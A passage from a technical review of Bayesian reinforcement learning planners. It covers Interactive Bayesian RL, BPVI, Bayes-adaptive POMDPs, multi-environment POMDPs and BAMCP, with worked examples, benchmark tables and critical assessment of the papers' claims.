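Hoang nevertheless considers Interactive Bayesian RL less rigid than the finite list, because its formula for the belief gives a positive density to models outside the sample. This advantage is limited because the agent averages only over the n sampled models when it compares actions, so the others have no direct influence on its choice. With a different basis, the method reduces to the finite-list planner.

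### BPVI and the cost of a decision

The main rival in the tests was an earlier method by Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent has beliefs about the game and about the other players' strategies. They wrote down the Bellman equation for these beliefs, judged it infeasible to solve in general, and proposed approximations. Hoang and Low call the one they compared against BPVI. It works as follows:

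1. Draw several models from the current belief and solve each one.
2. For each action, average its value over the solved models.
3. Estimate how much the agent would gain, on average, if it learned the action's true value and could change its decision accordingly.
4. Add this gain to the average value and take the action with the highest total.

The third step treats a single trial as if it revealed the action's value exactly. This can lead to too much exploration, as in the earlier two-step problem, where θ is either 0.2 or 0.8 and the safe reward is 0.55. If θ is 0.8 with probability 0.45, an agent that knew θ would earn 1.10 or 1.35 after a safe first action, for an average of 1.2125, and 0.75 or 1.60 after a risky one, for an average of 1.1325. Learning that the risky action is worth 1.60 would gain 0.3875 with probability 0.45, so the risky action gets a bonus of 0.174. The safe action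 gets a bonus of 0.018. BPVI therefore takes the risky action, with a total of 1.307 against 1.230. But the best plan that starts with the risky action earns about 1.07, while playing safe twice earns 1.10.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier acknowledge this weakness, but their method still did well on small games in which both players receive the same reward. In one game, the players earn 10 on average if they coordinate on either of two good outcomes, 2 if they settle for a safer one, and −20 if they aim for different good outcomes. Algorithms designed to force agreement on a good outcome reached one in almost every run, but they incurred so many penalties on the way that the Bayesian agents earned more discounted reward.

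BPVI draws and solves new models while the agent is acting. With n models and k rounds of value iteration, Hoang and Low estimate that this takes computation on the order of nk|S|²|U||V|, where U is the set of the agent's actions. Interactive Bayesian RL plans in advance, so at each step it only averages |B| stored α-functions over n samples, which takes computation on the order of |B|n.

For the traffic problem with n = 100, k = 10 and 100 sampled beliefs, the formulas give about 12 billion operations for BPVI and 10,000 for Interactive Bayesian RL. The BPVI figure is pessimistic because it allows for any state to follow any other. With only four possible next states, it falls to 54 million, still several thousand times the figure for Interactive Bayesian RL.

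### What "polynomial time" promises

Hoang and Low conclude that "the optimal policy can be approximated in polynomial time". Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, since backing up every sampled belief in every state once takes on the order of |S|²|U||V||B|²n operations, and each projection only requires solving a system of |B| linear equations.

But the user chooses |B| and n. Hoang and Low do not prove the much stronger claim that a polynomial number of beliefs and samples guarantees a policy within a given distance of the optimum. Without a bound on the error, the word "approximated" has no definite meaning here. An algorithm that always recommends the first action on its list also runs in polynomial time, and one could call its policy an approximation too.

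Results for similar planners suggest that such a bound would require a lot of computation. The number of beliefs needed to cover the reachable ones can grow exponentially with the number of candidate models. The number of prior samples needed can also grow exponentially with the number of parameters. If d parameters each have to be known to within a tenth of their range, only about one sample in 10ᵈ is close enough. Having few parameters therefore helps a great deal, but that depends on the chosen model, not the algorithm. Wang and colleagues do prove a bound for their finite-list planner. With high probability, the planner's loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of sampled models, provided the policy stays small and the planner solves the resulting POMDP well.

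The claim therefore does not conflict with the PSPACE-completeness of exact planning for POMDPs, because this algorithm may return a poor policy.

Even being polynomial in |S| is of limited help, because |S| grows exponentially with the number of cars. Each car in the traffic problem has six positions and five speeds, so two cars give 30² = 900 states, and five would give 30⁵, or about 24 million.

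The planner also has to choose a horizon. With the traffic problem's discount factor of 0.99, ten exact backups are guaranteed to reduce the largest error by only about 10%. A ten-step plan may still be adequate in practice, because crossing the junction takes about ten steps.

### A hundred drivers at an intersection

The traffic problem is modeled on a near-collision between two cars at the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles. The agent's car can accelerate, brake or keep its speed. The agent loses 1 point per step, earns 50 points for crossing the intersection and loses 250 for a collision.

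The other driver follows a model published by the transport researcher P. G. Gipps in 1981. Its four unknown parameters are acceleration, braking, reaction time and imperfection. The driver works out a safe speed from the distance between the cars and aims for it, unless the car's acceleration or the limit of 4 metres per second requires a lower one. The actual speed may fall below the target by a random amount that depends on the driver's imperfection. The prior is uniform over a range for each parameter.

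Hoang and Low drew 100 drivers from this prior and ran 20 simulations of 100 steps against each. They compared their method, Interactive Bayesian RL, with BPVI, with a car that knew the driver's parameters, and with a car that assumed the mean of each range. It closed roughly half of the gap between the car that assumed the means and the car that knew the parameters. Hoang and Low attribute most of the remaining gap to their car driving slowly until it has learned enough about the other driver.

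The result shows that the method can handle a problem of this size, but the comparison favours it. As Hoang and Low describe it, the car that assumed the means never updated them. A certainty-equivalent car would have learned from the driver's behaviour without planning to do so. Without a comparison to such a car, it is unclear how much of the gain came from planning to learn and how much from learning alone.

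The comparison with BPVI has a similar problem. BPVI works only with Dirichlet priors, so it had to learn the driver's behaviour separately in each state. The two cars therefore differed in both their knowledge and their planning method.

Hoang's thesis reports a later run of the same test, with 100 prior samples and 87 minutes of planning in advance. The comparison in this run is with the finite-list planner of Wang and colleagues instead of the car that assumed the means. Their planner had 100 models and an hour and a half to plan.

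| Car | Average discounted reward | Steps per crossing | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | 186.88 ± 3.75 | 9.66 | 2.46% |
| Interactive Bayesian RL | 170.88 ± 3.24 | 10.10 | 2.80% |
| BPVI | 167.43 ± 3.40 | 10.22 | 2.58% |
| Wang and colleagues | 134.22 ± 4.38 | 10.32 | 4.53% |

Interactive Bayesian RL clearly beat the finite-list planner, but its lead over BPVI was only 3.45 points, about the margin of error on either score, and BPVI had slightly fewer accidents. The 2013 paper called the advantage over BPVI significant, while Hoang describes BPVI as "marginally worse". This is weak support for the central idea, since BPVI could not apply what it learned in one state to another and still did almost as well. Perhaps good driving in this problem does not depend much on knowing the other driver.

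### Partners without shared traits

In the two smaller tests, the other agent's behaviour in each situation had its own independent Dirichlet prior. The tests compare ways of planning with this kind of prior, which BEETLE could also have used, so they provide little evidence about the benefit of arbitrary priors.

The first test is a two-agent version of the chain problem. Both agents move forward if they both choose *a* and return to the start if they both choose *b*. If they choose differently, they stay where they are and earn nothing. Agreeing on *a* in the last state earns 10, and agreeing on *b* earns 2 in any state except the first. The second test is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The opponent's choice depends on what both players did in the previous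 round, so the agent can create a situation to see how the opponent reacts.

Hoang and Low drew 100 opponents from the prior for each game and again ran 20 simulations of 100 steps against each. Their method earned more reward than BPVI and two other multi-agent learning methods, Hyper-Q and Meta-Strategy. Meta-Strategy is designed to guarantee a minimum payoff, but in the chain that minimum is zero because a partner can always refuse to coordinate.

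| Game | Online time, Interactive Bayesian RL | Online time, BPVI |
|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 2.5 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | 1.74 hours | 4 hours |

These times cover 200,000 decisions, so both methods took less than a tenth of a second per decision. In the chain, Interactive Bayesian RL took about 0.045 seconds and BPVI about 0.076. The difference is far smaller than the one calculated for the traffic problem because these games have few states. Interactive Bayesian RL also spent a few hours planning for the chain in advance, so its total computing time was not necessarily lower. Planning in advance is useful when decisions must be fast or the agent will use the same policy many times.

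Testing against opponents drawn from the planner's own prior favours a Bayesian planner, which is designed to maximize average reward over that prior. Hoang later used opponents from a different distribution, on a chain with rewards of 50 and 10. Interactive Bayesian RL and BEETLE both earned 8.19, compared with 5.87 for the finite-list planner and 5.32 for BPVI. The thesis gives the opponents' Dirichlet counts as 8 for *a* and 2 for *b*, but this is probably a misprint. Always choosing *a* would earn about 120 against opponents who choose *a* 80% of the time. With the counts reversed, it would earn about 5, which fits the reported scores.

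Hoang also ran the methods on the original single-agent chain, where knowing the true probabilities would earn 3,677.

| Chain | Free parameters | Interactive Bayesian RL | BEETLE | Wang and colleagues | BPVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 1 | 3,666 | 3,650 | 3,673 | 2,953 |
| Semi-tied | 2 | 3,031 | 3,648 | 3,603 | 3,302 |
| Full | 40 | 1,928 | 1,754 | 1,630 | 3,530 |

On the full chain, all three methods that plan in advance did badly, while BPVI, which keeps replanning from its current belief, came close to the optimum. Interactive Bayesian RL was also the worst of the four on the semi-tied chain, where even certainty equivalence had scored higher in the earlier tests. Oddly, BPVI did better the less it knew about the chain. Hoang notes that the work was aimed at problems that independent Dirichlet priors cannot describe well, not at the chain. Still, the more general method can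 do worse than BEETLE even with only two unknown parameters.

The results do support one practical advantage of Interactive Bayesian RL, which is that its planning time depends mainly on the number of samples, whereas BEETLE's rises with the number of unknown parameters. For a test of 100 steps on the full chain, BEETLE planned for 221 seconds and Interactive Bayesian RL for 148. On the tied chain, BEETLE took only 30 seconds, while Interactive Bayesian RL took 615 with 300 samples instead of 100.

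### Agents that reason about each other

Interactive Bayesian RL models another agent's behavior but not its thinking. In the older interactive POMDP framework, described in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005), an agent can hold beliefs about other agents' abilities, preferences and beliefs. Those beliefs may in turn concern the first agent, and so on. The framework does not specify how to choose a prior over such models.

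Nested beliefs make planning harder. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) explains that the problem is hard to rewrite as an ordinary POMDP because the transition probabilities would depend on how the other agents update their beliefs and solve their own planning problems. *Bayes-Adaptive Interactive POMDPs* adds unknown transition and observation probabilities to the nested beliefs, which makes the space of possible beliefs even larger. Hoang and Low avoid the nesting by treating the other agent as a set of action probabilities. This works for a driver with steady habits, but an opponent who is also trying to work out the agent's strategy would be hard to describe this way.

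Their other 2013 method, *Interactive POMDP Lite*, first predicts the other agent's intentions and then plans using that prediction. Its loss in performance is guaranteed to grow at most linearly with the prediction error, a type of guarantee that Interactive Bayesian RL lacks.

In *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021) used the Bayesian framework without its α-functions. They regard the exact problem as intractable in most settings and the earlier approximations as limited to small environments and simple models of other agents. Their method, MeLIBA, trains neural networks by playing against many agents drawn from the prior. One network learns to summarize the history as an approximate belief about the other agent by predicting that agent's next actions. Another learns to choose actions based on the state and this belief.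 The belief has one part for the other agent's fixed character and one for its changing mental state, so the method can represent opponents that react to what has happened.

In a game where two agents collect coloured coins, MeLIBA scored 10.1. A network that received the history but did not learn to predict the partner scored 7.7, and a policy that could not adapt scored 1.3, so the explicit model of the partner helped. However, the prior contained only three hand-written partners, and the agent met the same three in training and testing. Zintgraf and colleagues did not compare MeLIBA with Hoang and Low's planner, so their results do not show which method is better on a problem small enough for both.

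## Hidden states and finite lists of candidate models, 2007 to 2026

BEETLE and Interactive Bayesian RL both assume that the agent sees the physical state, so it always knows which count to raise. A robot with unreliable sensors, however, must learn how its motors and sensors behave without knowing exactly where it was when it moved.

In Tiger, a standard test problem, an agent stands in front of two closed doors with a tiger behind one of them. It can open a door or listen, and listening identifies the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85. In *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs*, Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau (2007) let the agent learn this accuracy separately for each position of the tiger. The agent starts with counts of 5 correct and 3 wrong sounds for each position, so it initially expects an accuracy of 62.5%.

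Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left. If the tiger is there, the sound was correct, and the counts for the left position become (6,3). If the tiger is on the right, the sound was wrong, and the counts for the right position become (5,4). The agent keeps both possibilities, with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375. After a second sound from the left, the probabilities become 5/7 and 2/7, because that sound had probability 6/9 under the first possibility and 4/9 under the second.

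The belief is now a mixture of two components, and it stays that size until the agent opens a door. The tiger then moves behind a random door, and each component splits in two. In general, each step can multiply the number of components by the number of physical states, |S|. Ross and colleagues prove that there are at most |S|^(t+1) components after t steps, which is ten million for ten states and six steps.

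### Counts that the agent cannot see

Their model, the Bayes-adaptive POMDP, makes the counts part of the hidden state. A hidden state is a triple (s,φ,ψ), where φ counts transitions and ψ counts observations. After action a, the probability of moving to s′ and observing o is the product of two predicted probabilities:

φ(s,a,s′) / Σ φ(s,a,·) × ψ(s′,a,o) / Σ ψ(s′,a,·)

The two matching counts then rise by one. This is a POMDP with fully known dynamics, but it has infinitely many hidden states because the counts have no upper limit. The agent knows its counts in a BAMDP, but here it has only a probability distribution over what they would be if it had seen every state.

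Hidden states also make the prior more important. If the agent in Tiger started with flat counts of (1,1) for both positions, it would learn nothing about the tiger's position from a sound on the left, because it wouldn't know whether its hearing is usually right or usually wrong. More listening wouldn't help, since reversing both the tiger's positions and the accuracies leaves the probability of every sequence of sounds unchanged. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011) note in *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* that when several parameter values fit the data equally well, any of them is good enough for predicting observations. In Tiger, however, these values can lead the agent to choose different doors. The initial counts of (5,3) resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the agent's hearing is better than chance.

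### Capping the counts

When the counts are large, one more observation barely changes the agent's predictions. Ross and colleagues use this to make the problem finite by capping the total count for each state and action. Whenever an observation would push a total above the cap, they replace the counts with the closest allowed counts. They prove that for every ε there is a cap at which this changes the value of any plan by less than ε/(1 − γ).

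The result justifies using ordinary POMDP planners, but the cap is very high. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.95, and an allowed error of 1 (5% of the largest possible return), the formula gives a cap of about 1.7 million observations for each state and action. In Tiger, the counts for listening alone could then take about 2 × 10²⁴ combinations of values. Ross and colleagues expect the finite problem to be intractable even for small domains.

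In their tests, the agent instead looked three steps ahead from its current belief and kept only a few components of the mixture. Keeping the two most probable components worked well over 100 rounds of Tiger. When components were chosen at random, the agent needed 64 to do better than one that never learned. Two may have been enough because the tiger has only two positions. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2017), in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, still called the model impractical for any non-trivial domain with the methods available until then.

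### BEETLE with hidden states

Poupart and Vlassis extended BEETLE to the same kind of problem. Their beliefs are mixtures of products of Dirichlet distributions, and they prove that Bayes' rule turns any such mixture into another one. An α-function now depends on the hidden physical state as well as on θ, and a backup has the form

α(s,θ) = R(s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a,θ) αₒ(s′,θ)

where o is what the agent observes in s′. The agent can't see s′, so it has to continue with the same plan in all next states that look alike. The α-functions remain polynomials in θ, for the same reason as in BEETLE.

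The beliefs and the α-functions now each grow by a factor of up to |S| per step. With five states, ten steps can produce nearly ten million components in the belief and as many terms in an α-function. To average the α-function over the belief, the planner combines every term with every component, which takes about 10¹⁴ products. Poupart and Vlassis therefore shorten both the beliefs and the α-functions.

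Poupart and Vlassis's planner can choose when to gather information about the model. An earlier method for learning POMDPs, by Jaulmes, Pineau and Precup, relied on an oracle that the agent could query for the true state. Poupart and Vlassis need no oracle because the Bellman equation accounts for the value of information.

### Drawing a list of models

A finite list of candidate models avoids both kinds of growth. Monte Carlo Bayesian RL (Wang et al., 2012) draws K complete models from the prior before planning starts. It then treats the index of the true model as a hidden state that never changes, and solves the resulting POMDP with a point-based planner such as SARSOP. The prior can have any form, since the method only samples from it.

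If the physical state is also hidden, the belief consists of K|S| probabilities, no matter how long the agent acts. For Tiger with 100 candidate models, the belief has 200 probabilities.

The sample bound that Wang and colleagues prove rests on a familiar idea from statistics. Suppose the planner compares M plans whose expected returns all lie within a range of width D. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average return of one plan over K random models differs from its average under the prior by more than t with probability at most 2 exp(−2Kt²/D²). To have all M estimates within t with probability 1 − τ, it is enough to draw

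K = D² ln(2M/τ) / (2t²)

models. The plan that looks best on the list is then at most 2t worse than the best plan under the prior. The loss therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, as in their theorem, which measures M by the size of the policy.

The formula does not depend on the number of unknown parameters. A list of models from a 40-dimensional space will almost certainly miss the true one, but it can still rank a small set of plans correctly on average. However, M grows very quickly with the size of the plans. Even for the five different plans in the two-step problem with a safe reward of 0.55, the formula requires about 4,240 models to keep the loss below 0.1 with 95% probability. This number is pessimistic, since a list containing only 0.2 and 0.8 already leads to the right first action.

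### The same list as a basis

Hoang and Low reach the finite list from another direction, as a special case of projecting α-functions onto a basis. Let θ¹, …, θᴷ be the sampled models, and let the basis function Ψⱼ(θ) equal 1 if θ = θʲ and 0 otherwise. The projection of an α-function is c₁Ψ₁ + … + c_KΨ_K. At θʲ every basis function except Ψⱼ is zero, so the projection matches the α-function there only if

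cⱼ = α(θʲ)

The weights are the values of the α-function at the sampled models. Now replace the α-functions on the right-hand side of a backup with their projections and evaluate the result at θʲ:

new cⱼ = Σᵥ p(v|s,θʲ) [ r(s,u,v) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,u,v) cⱼ(s′,v) ]

Here cⱼ(s′,v) is the j-th weight of the plan the agent follows after seeing v and reaching s′. This is the α-vector backup of a POMDP in which one of K models is true, so any planner for discrete POMDPs can carry it out.

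For example, "risky, then repeat only after a win" has the α-function 0.55 + 0.45θ + θ². On a list containing θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8, its weights are 0.68 and 1.55, the same α-vector as in the two-model example.

Hoang and Low's derivation starts from the integral of the squared error over all θ. Changing a function at K isolated points does not change its integral, so every choice of weights would minimize it. They get a unique answer because they set the derivative to zero at each θ separately. Summing the squared error over the sampled models instead of integrating gives the same weights without this problem.

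With this basis, the projection causes no error at the models on the list. Each stored number is the true expected return of a specific plan under one of these models, unlike the numbers BEETLE stored after projecting polynomials onto Dirichlet densities. But the planner has no information about models between or beyond the sampled ones.

### When the true model is missing

According to Ross and colleagues, the posterior converges to the true parameters if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of them and the parameters can be distinguished using the data. A prior over a finite list of models fails the first condition unless the list contains the true model. If the true model is missing, the agent tends to become certain of whichever listed model predicts the data best, even though that model is false.

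Suppose the list contains 0.2 and 0.8, the true θ is 0.6, and the safe action earns 0.7. If the agent keeps trying the risky action, wins will outnumber losses in the long run, and its belief will approach certainty that θ = 0.8. It will then take the risky action indefinitely and earn 0.6 per step instead of 0.7. If θ is 0.5, the belief never converges. The difference between wins and losses is a symmetric random walk, so an agent that keeps taking the risky action will forever alternate between being more than 99.9% sure of one model and being just as sure of the other.

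In the chain problem with 40 unknown parameters, adding the true model to the list of candidates more than doubled the reward that Wang and colleagues' planner earned.

### A good average or a guarantee

Sometimes the list of candidate models comes from people instead of a prior. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* gives the example of experts who disagree about how to model an endangered bird population. If nobody can say how likely each expert is to be right, a suitable policy may be the one with the best worst-case result across the candidate environments, which is the max-min criterion. The experts have to measure rewards on the same scale, or the one with the most extreme numbers will dominate the result.

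Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, compare this goal with the goal of doing well on average under a prior. A version of their card game shows the difference. Deck A contains three copies of card 1 and two of card 2. Deck B contains one copy of card 1 and three of card 2. A player draws one card from an unknown deck and has to name the card that has more copies in that deck. The table gives the probability of winning.

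| Plan | Deck A | Deck B |
|---|---|---|
| Name the card drawn | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Always name card 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always name card 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Name the other card | 0.40 | 0.25 |

If both decks are equally likely, the best plan is to name the card drawn, which wins with probability 0.675. Depending on the deck, however, that probability could be as low as 0.60. The player can guarantee a higher probability by randomizing between two plans: with probability 20/23, name the card drawn, and otherwise name card 1 regardless of the draw. This wins with probability 15/23, or about 0.652, whichever deck is used. Randomizing is often necessary to get the best guarantee, though never to maximize an average.

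No policy guarantees a probability of winning above 15/23. If deck A has prior probability 15/23, the best policy wins with probability 15/23 on average, and a policy's guarantee can't exceed its average. Bordais and Raskin give the value for these two decks as 2/3, which this calculation rules out. They prove that, in general, the best guarantee equals the best average under the least favourable prior. Their proof uses von Neumann's minimax theorem and treats the problem as a game in which an opponent picks the environment.

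### α-vectors for the worst case

The solver in *Multi-Environment POMDPs* uses the same idea. It makes the environment part of the hidden state and lets an opponent choose the initial belief about it. Ordinary backups produce the α-vectors without using this belief. In the card game, the rows of the table are the α-vectors.

After the last backup, a linear program finds the opponent's best belief. It looks for the belief b and the smallest number v such that

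v ≥ Σ b(i) α(i), summed over environments i, for every α-vector

For the card game, the solution gives deck A a probability of 15/23, with v = 15/23. Two constraints hold with equality there, those for "name the card drawn" and "always name card 1", and the player should mix these two plans.

For larger problems, the paper combines linear programming with HSVI. HSVI normally searches from one known initial belief, but the new version, AB-HSVI, has to account for an initial belief that the opponent chooses. The environment stays fixed once the opponent has picked it. Many earlier robust planning methods let the model change at every step, which makes the agent too cautious when the true model is fixed, because it can never rule out any candidate.

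Brice and colleagues later wrote a faster exact solver for finite horizons. For each belief that can arise, it lists each plan's expected return in every environment, and deletes any list that another beats in all of them. On a robot navigation problem with two environments and two steps, it took 0.02 seconds, compared with 304 seconds for the 2025 solver. With six steps it took about 15 minutes, while the older solver did not finish within an hour. The older solver is designed for approximation, and they ran it with a permitted error of zero, but they report that permitting a larger error made little difference to its speed. The longest horizon they solved was seven steps.

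### How hard a few models can be

Research on multi-environment problems has largely settled whether planning is still as hard as in general POMDPs when the hidden part of the state never changes. In the table, "winning" means achieving a goal, such as eventually reaching a target state.

| Problem | Good average under a prior | Guarantee in every environment |
|---|---|---|
| Visible state: can the agent win with probability arbitrarily close to 1? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
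| The same, for a fixed number of environments | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Visible state: best probability of winning to within ε, two environments | Not polynomial unless P = NP | NP-hard |
| Visible state: total reward over k steps | In PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| Hidden state: total reward over k steps | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| No observations, or no randomness within an environment: total reward over k steps | NP-complete | NP-complete |

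Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, proved the results in the first two rows for the guarantee. They illustrate the question with two card games. If one card is missing from a standard deck, a player who may draw and reshuffle as often as necessary can wait until the other 51 have appeared, name the missing card, and win with probability 1. If one card appears twice, the player can only guess the most frequent card after many draws, so the probability of winning can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it.

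For this question, the two goals are equivalent. If the least likely environment has prior probability 0.1 and the agent loses with probability 0.001 on average, it loses with probability at most 0.01 in every environment. Bordais and Raskin use this argument to extend the results to agents with a prior. Planning with a fixed hidden parameter is therefore still not easy, but it is easier than planning in general POMDPs, for which the question is undecidable.

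The third row may seem surprising, because with two models the belief is a single number p. Bordais and Raskin show that changing p by some amount changes the best probability of winning by at most that amount. For a problem with k steps, a planner can therefore round p to a multiple of ε/k after every step and keep the total error below ε, using a table with only about |S|k²/ε entries. Such problems with two models are hard only if ε may be extremely small, for instance if it shrinks tenfold with each extra digit of the input. With n models, the table would have about (k/ε)ⁿ⁻¹ beliefs for every state and step.

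Bordais and Raskin also give an algorithm for any number of environments and no fixed horizon. It counts only the transitions whose probabilities differ between environments. After enough of these, the agent has very probably come close to ruling out one of the environments, so the algorithm drops it, with little effect on the result, and continues with a shorter list. More similar environments require more transitions. Telling a probability of 0.49 from one of 0.51 takes about a thousand times as many trials as telling 0.2 from 0.8. The algorithm needs only polynomial memory if the length of the input grows in proportion to the numbers in its probabilities, and exponential memory if those numbers are written in ordinary digits. The earlier algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues needed doubly exponential memory for the guarantee.

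Brice and colleagues prove that when states are hidden and the number of steps is fixed, computing a guarantee is PSPACE-complete, as is computing an average. With n environments, the agent never needs to randomize over more than n deterministic policies. Each policy may be exponentially long, but an algorithm can build it one branch at a time and keep only its n expected returns.

*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (October 2026) examines which easier kinds of problem stay easy when there are several environments and the agent needs a guarantee. For an agent that sees the state, planning goes from polynomial time to PSPACE-complete, even if the environments differ only in the labels by which the agent recognizes the states. For an agent that receives no observations, planning is NP-complete with one environment and remains so with several. Drawing one such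 environment at random gives another problem without observations, so the best policy is still a random choice among at most n fixed sequences of actions.

The paper also finds a memory threshold at which the difficulty of planning changes. If an agent without observations can distinguish at least n memory states, it can draw one of the n sequences at the start and remember which one it is following. Planning is then NP-complete. If its memory is limited to a fixed fraction of n, such as half, it may have to make some of its random choices independently at different steps. Finding the best probabilities for these choices is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

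## Searching from the current belief and learning policies, 2000 to 2026

A policy computed in advance must specify an action for every belief the agent might reach. In the five-state chain with unknown dynamics, 1,000 steps can lead to as many as 10⁸⁶ combinations of counts, and BEETLE had to select its 2,000 sample beliefs before the agent had any data. A planner that runs while the agent acts only has to choose an action for the current belief. With two actions and five possible next states, looking three steps ahead from that belief involves at most 1,000 sequences of actions and results.

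Wang, Lizotte and colleagues (2005), in *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization*, argued for planning online because a precomputed approximation can't be equally accurate everywhere and isn't guaranteed to be accurate at the beliefs that come up in a particular run. But an agent that plans online has to compute before every action, and they accepted that precomputing may be the only option for an agent that must act in real time.

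### Looking ahead by sampling

Their method builds on sparse sampling, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng developed for ordinary MDPs. From the current state, the planner tries every action, draws C possible next states for each, and repeats this from each sampled state to a depth of d steps. It then works back from the end, averaging over the sampled states and choosing the best action at each decision. The accuracy does not depend on the number of states, so the method also works on hyperstates, even though there are infinitely many of them. However, the tree has about (|A|C)ᵈ nodes, which is ten billion for two actions, five samples per action and ten steps.

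Wang, Lizotte and colleagues save computation by growing the tree unevenly. At each decision in the tree, the planner draws one model from the belief at that point, solves it, and follows the action that is best in that model. Most of the search therefore goes to actions that are likely to be best. The planner uses the drawn models only to decide where to grow the tree, and makes its final choice using the averages it works back through the tree.

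In their tests, they let every lookahead method build the same number of nodes. On bandits with five independent arms, the lookahead methods beat rules that did not look ahead, but the uneven tree did little better than an ordinary one. It did clearly better when the agent could choose from a continuous range of actions and similar actions had similar rewards. They did not compare it with a precomputed policy, and left it to future work to verify that "the perceived advantages of the on-line approach are real".

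### One model per simulation

Bayesian sparse sampling updates the belief and solves a model at every node it passes. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, avoid both. Their planner, BAMCP (Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning), repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. It draws one value of θ from the agent's current belief.
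2. It simulates a run from the current state, using that θ throughout. As long as the run follows a history already in the tree, the planner chooses actions using the results of earlier simulations.
3. When the run leaves the tree, the planner adds one new node and finishes the run with a simple default policy.
4. It adds the discounted return to the running average for every action taken inside the tree.

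The agent then takes the action with the highest average at the root. To choose actions inside the tree, the planner uses a standard rule called UCT, which picks the action with the highest value of

Q + c √(log N / n)

where Q is the action's average return at that node, n is the number of times simulations have tried it there, N is the number of visits to the node, and c is a constant. After 1,000 visits with c = 3, the second term is 0.26 for an action tried 900 times and 2.49 for one tried ten times. The planner thus concentrates on promising actions but never abandons the others for good.

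BAMCP's simulations reflect what the agent would learn, even though the algorithm never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree. In the example where θ is either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, suppose 1,000 simulations begin with the risky action. About 500 use θ = 0.2 and produce 100 wins, and the other 500 use θ = 0.8 and produce 400 wins. Of the 500 simulations that continue after a win, 80% therefore have θ = 0.8, which is the probability Bayes' rule gives. If they all take the risky action again, they win 68% of the time, as a planner that updated its belief would predict.

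At every node, the values of θ that reach it also follow the belief that the agent would hold after the simulated history. This is because the planner chooses simulated actions without using the sampled θ, so, as in a real history, these choices don't affect the posterior.

This works only if the planner keeps the same θ for the whole simulation. If it drew a new θ from the root belief at every step, a win would not make another win more likely, and the search would reduce to certainty equivalence. Guez and colleagues took the idea from POMCP, an earlier POMDP planner that draws a hidden state at the root.

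Because the simulated transitions have the right probabilities, the search is equivalent to running UCT on the BAMDP, and an existing convergence proof for UCT applies. As the number of simulations grows, the value at the root approaches the Bayes-optimal value, apart from a small error from ending simulations early. If rewards are at most 1, γ = 0.95, and the planner ignores rewards once their discounted size is below 0.01, simulations last 90 steps and this error is at most 0.2, or 1% of the largest possible return.

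The theorem does not bound how many simulations this takes. Guez and colleagues note that UCT can overlook a good plan for a long time if the plan is in a part of the tree where rewards are usually low. For the rewards and discount factor in the main experiments, the theorem's example of a suitable constant c is any value above 20, but those experiments used 3.

They also tested BAMCP on an infinite-horizon version of the safe-or-risky problem, with a safe reward of 0.5 and γ = 0.95. The Gittins index, an exact method for bandits with independent arms, gives the optimal action. At a belief of Beta(17,19), the risky action's expected probability of winning is only 0.472, but the Bayes-optimal agent still tries it. BAMCP converges slowly in such cases, but choosing the wrong action loses little value because the two actions are worth 10.088 and 10.0836.

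### Benchmarks and an infinite grid

Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with three other methods that plan while the agent acts. BFS3 searches a tree using upper and lower bounds, SBOSS merges several sampled models into one optimistic model, and BEB adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. The table gives the total undiscounted reward.

| Problem | States | Steps | Planning time per step | BAMCP | BFS3 | SBOSS | BEB |
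|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double loop | 9 | 1,000 | 0.25 s | 387.6 | 382.2 | 371.5 | 386 |
| Small grid | 25 | 1,000 | 1 s | 72.9 | 66 | 59.3 | 67.5 |
| Larger grid | 100 | 2,000 | 1 s | 32.7 | 10.4 | 21.8 | 10 |
| Maze with three flags | 264 | 20,000 | 1.5 s | 965.2 | 240.9 | 671.3 | 184.6 |

On the double loop, the differences were too small to matter. On the larger problems, BAMCP scored much higher, even though Guez and colleagues tuned the other algorithms' parameters separately for each problem and kept BAMCP's exploration constant fixed. They attribute BFS3's low score in the maze to its upper bounds, which stay too high until the tree is deep enough to contain a complete solution. BAMCP can benefit from a single successful simulation, because the high return immediately raises the averages along that path.

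Two additions also helped BAMCP. It uses the agent's real experience to learn the default policy that finishes each simulation, so simulations tend to head towards rewards the agent has already found. It also draws only the transition probabilities that a simulation needs, which made planning in the maze 35 times as fast.

These problems are tiny by current standards. A more demanding test was a grid with infinitely many cells, in which each column has an unknown parameter pᵢ and each row an unknown parameter qⱼ. A cell contains a reward with probability pᵢqⱼ. On average, two cells in nine contain a reward, and finding one raises the agent's expectations for the whole row and column. The posterior has no simple formula, so the planner has to approximate it by sampling, which is slow. BAMCP does this only at the root, whereas earlier tree searches would have to do it at every node. BAMCP's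 reward rose with planning time and fell when the researchers swapped the row and column priors.

### Acting on one sampled model

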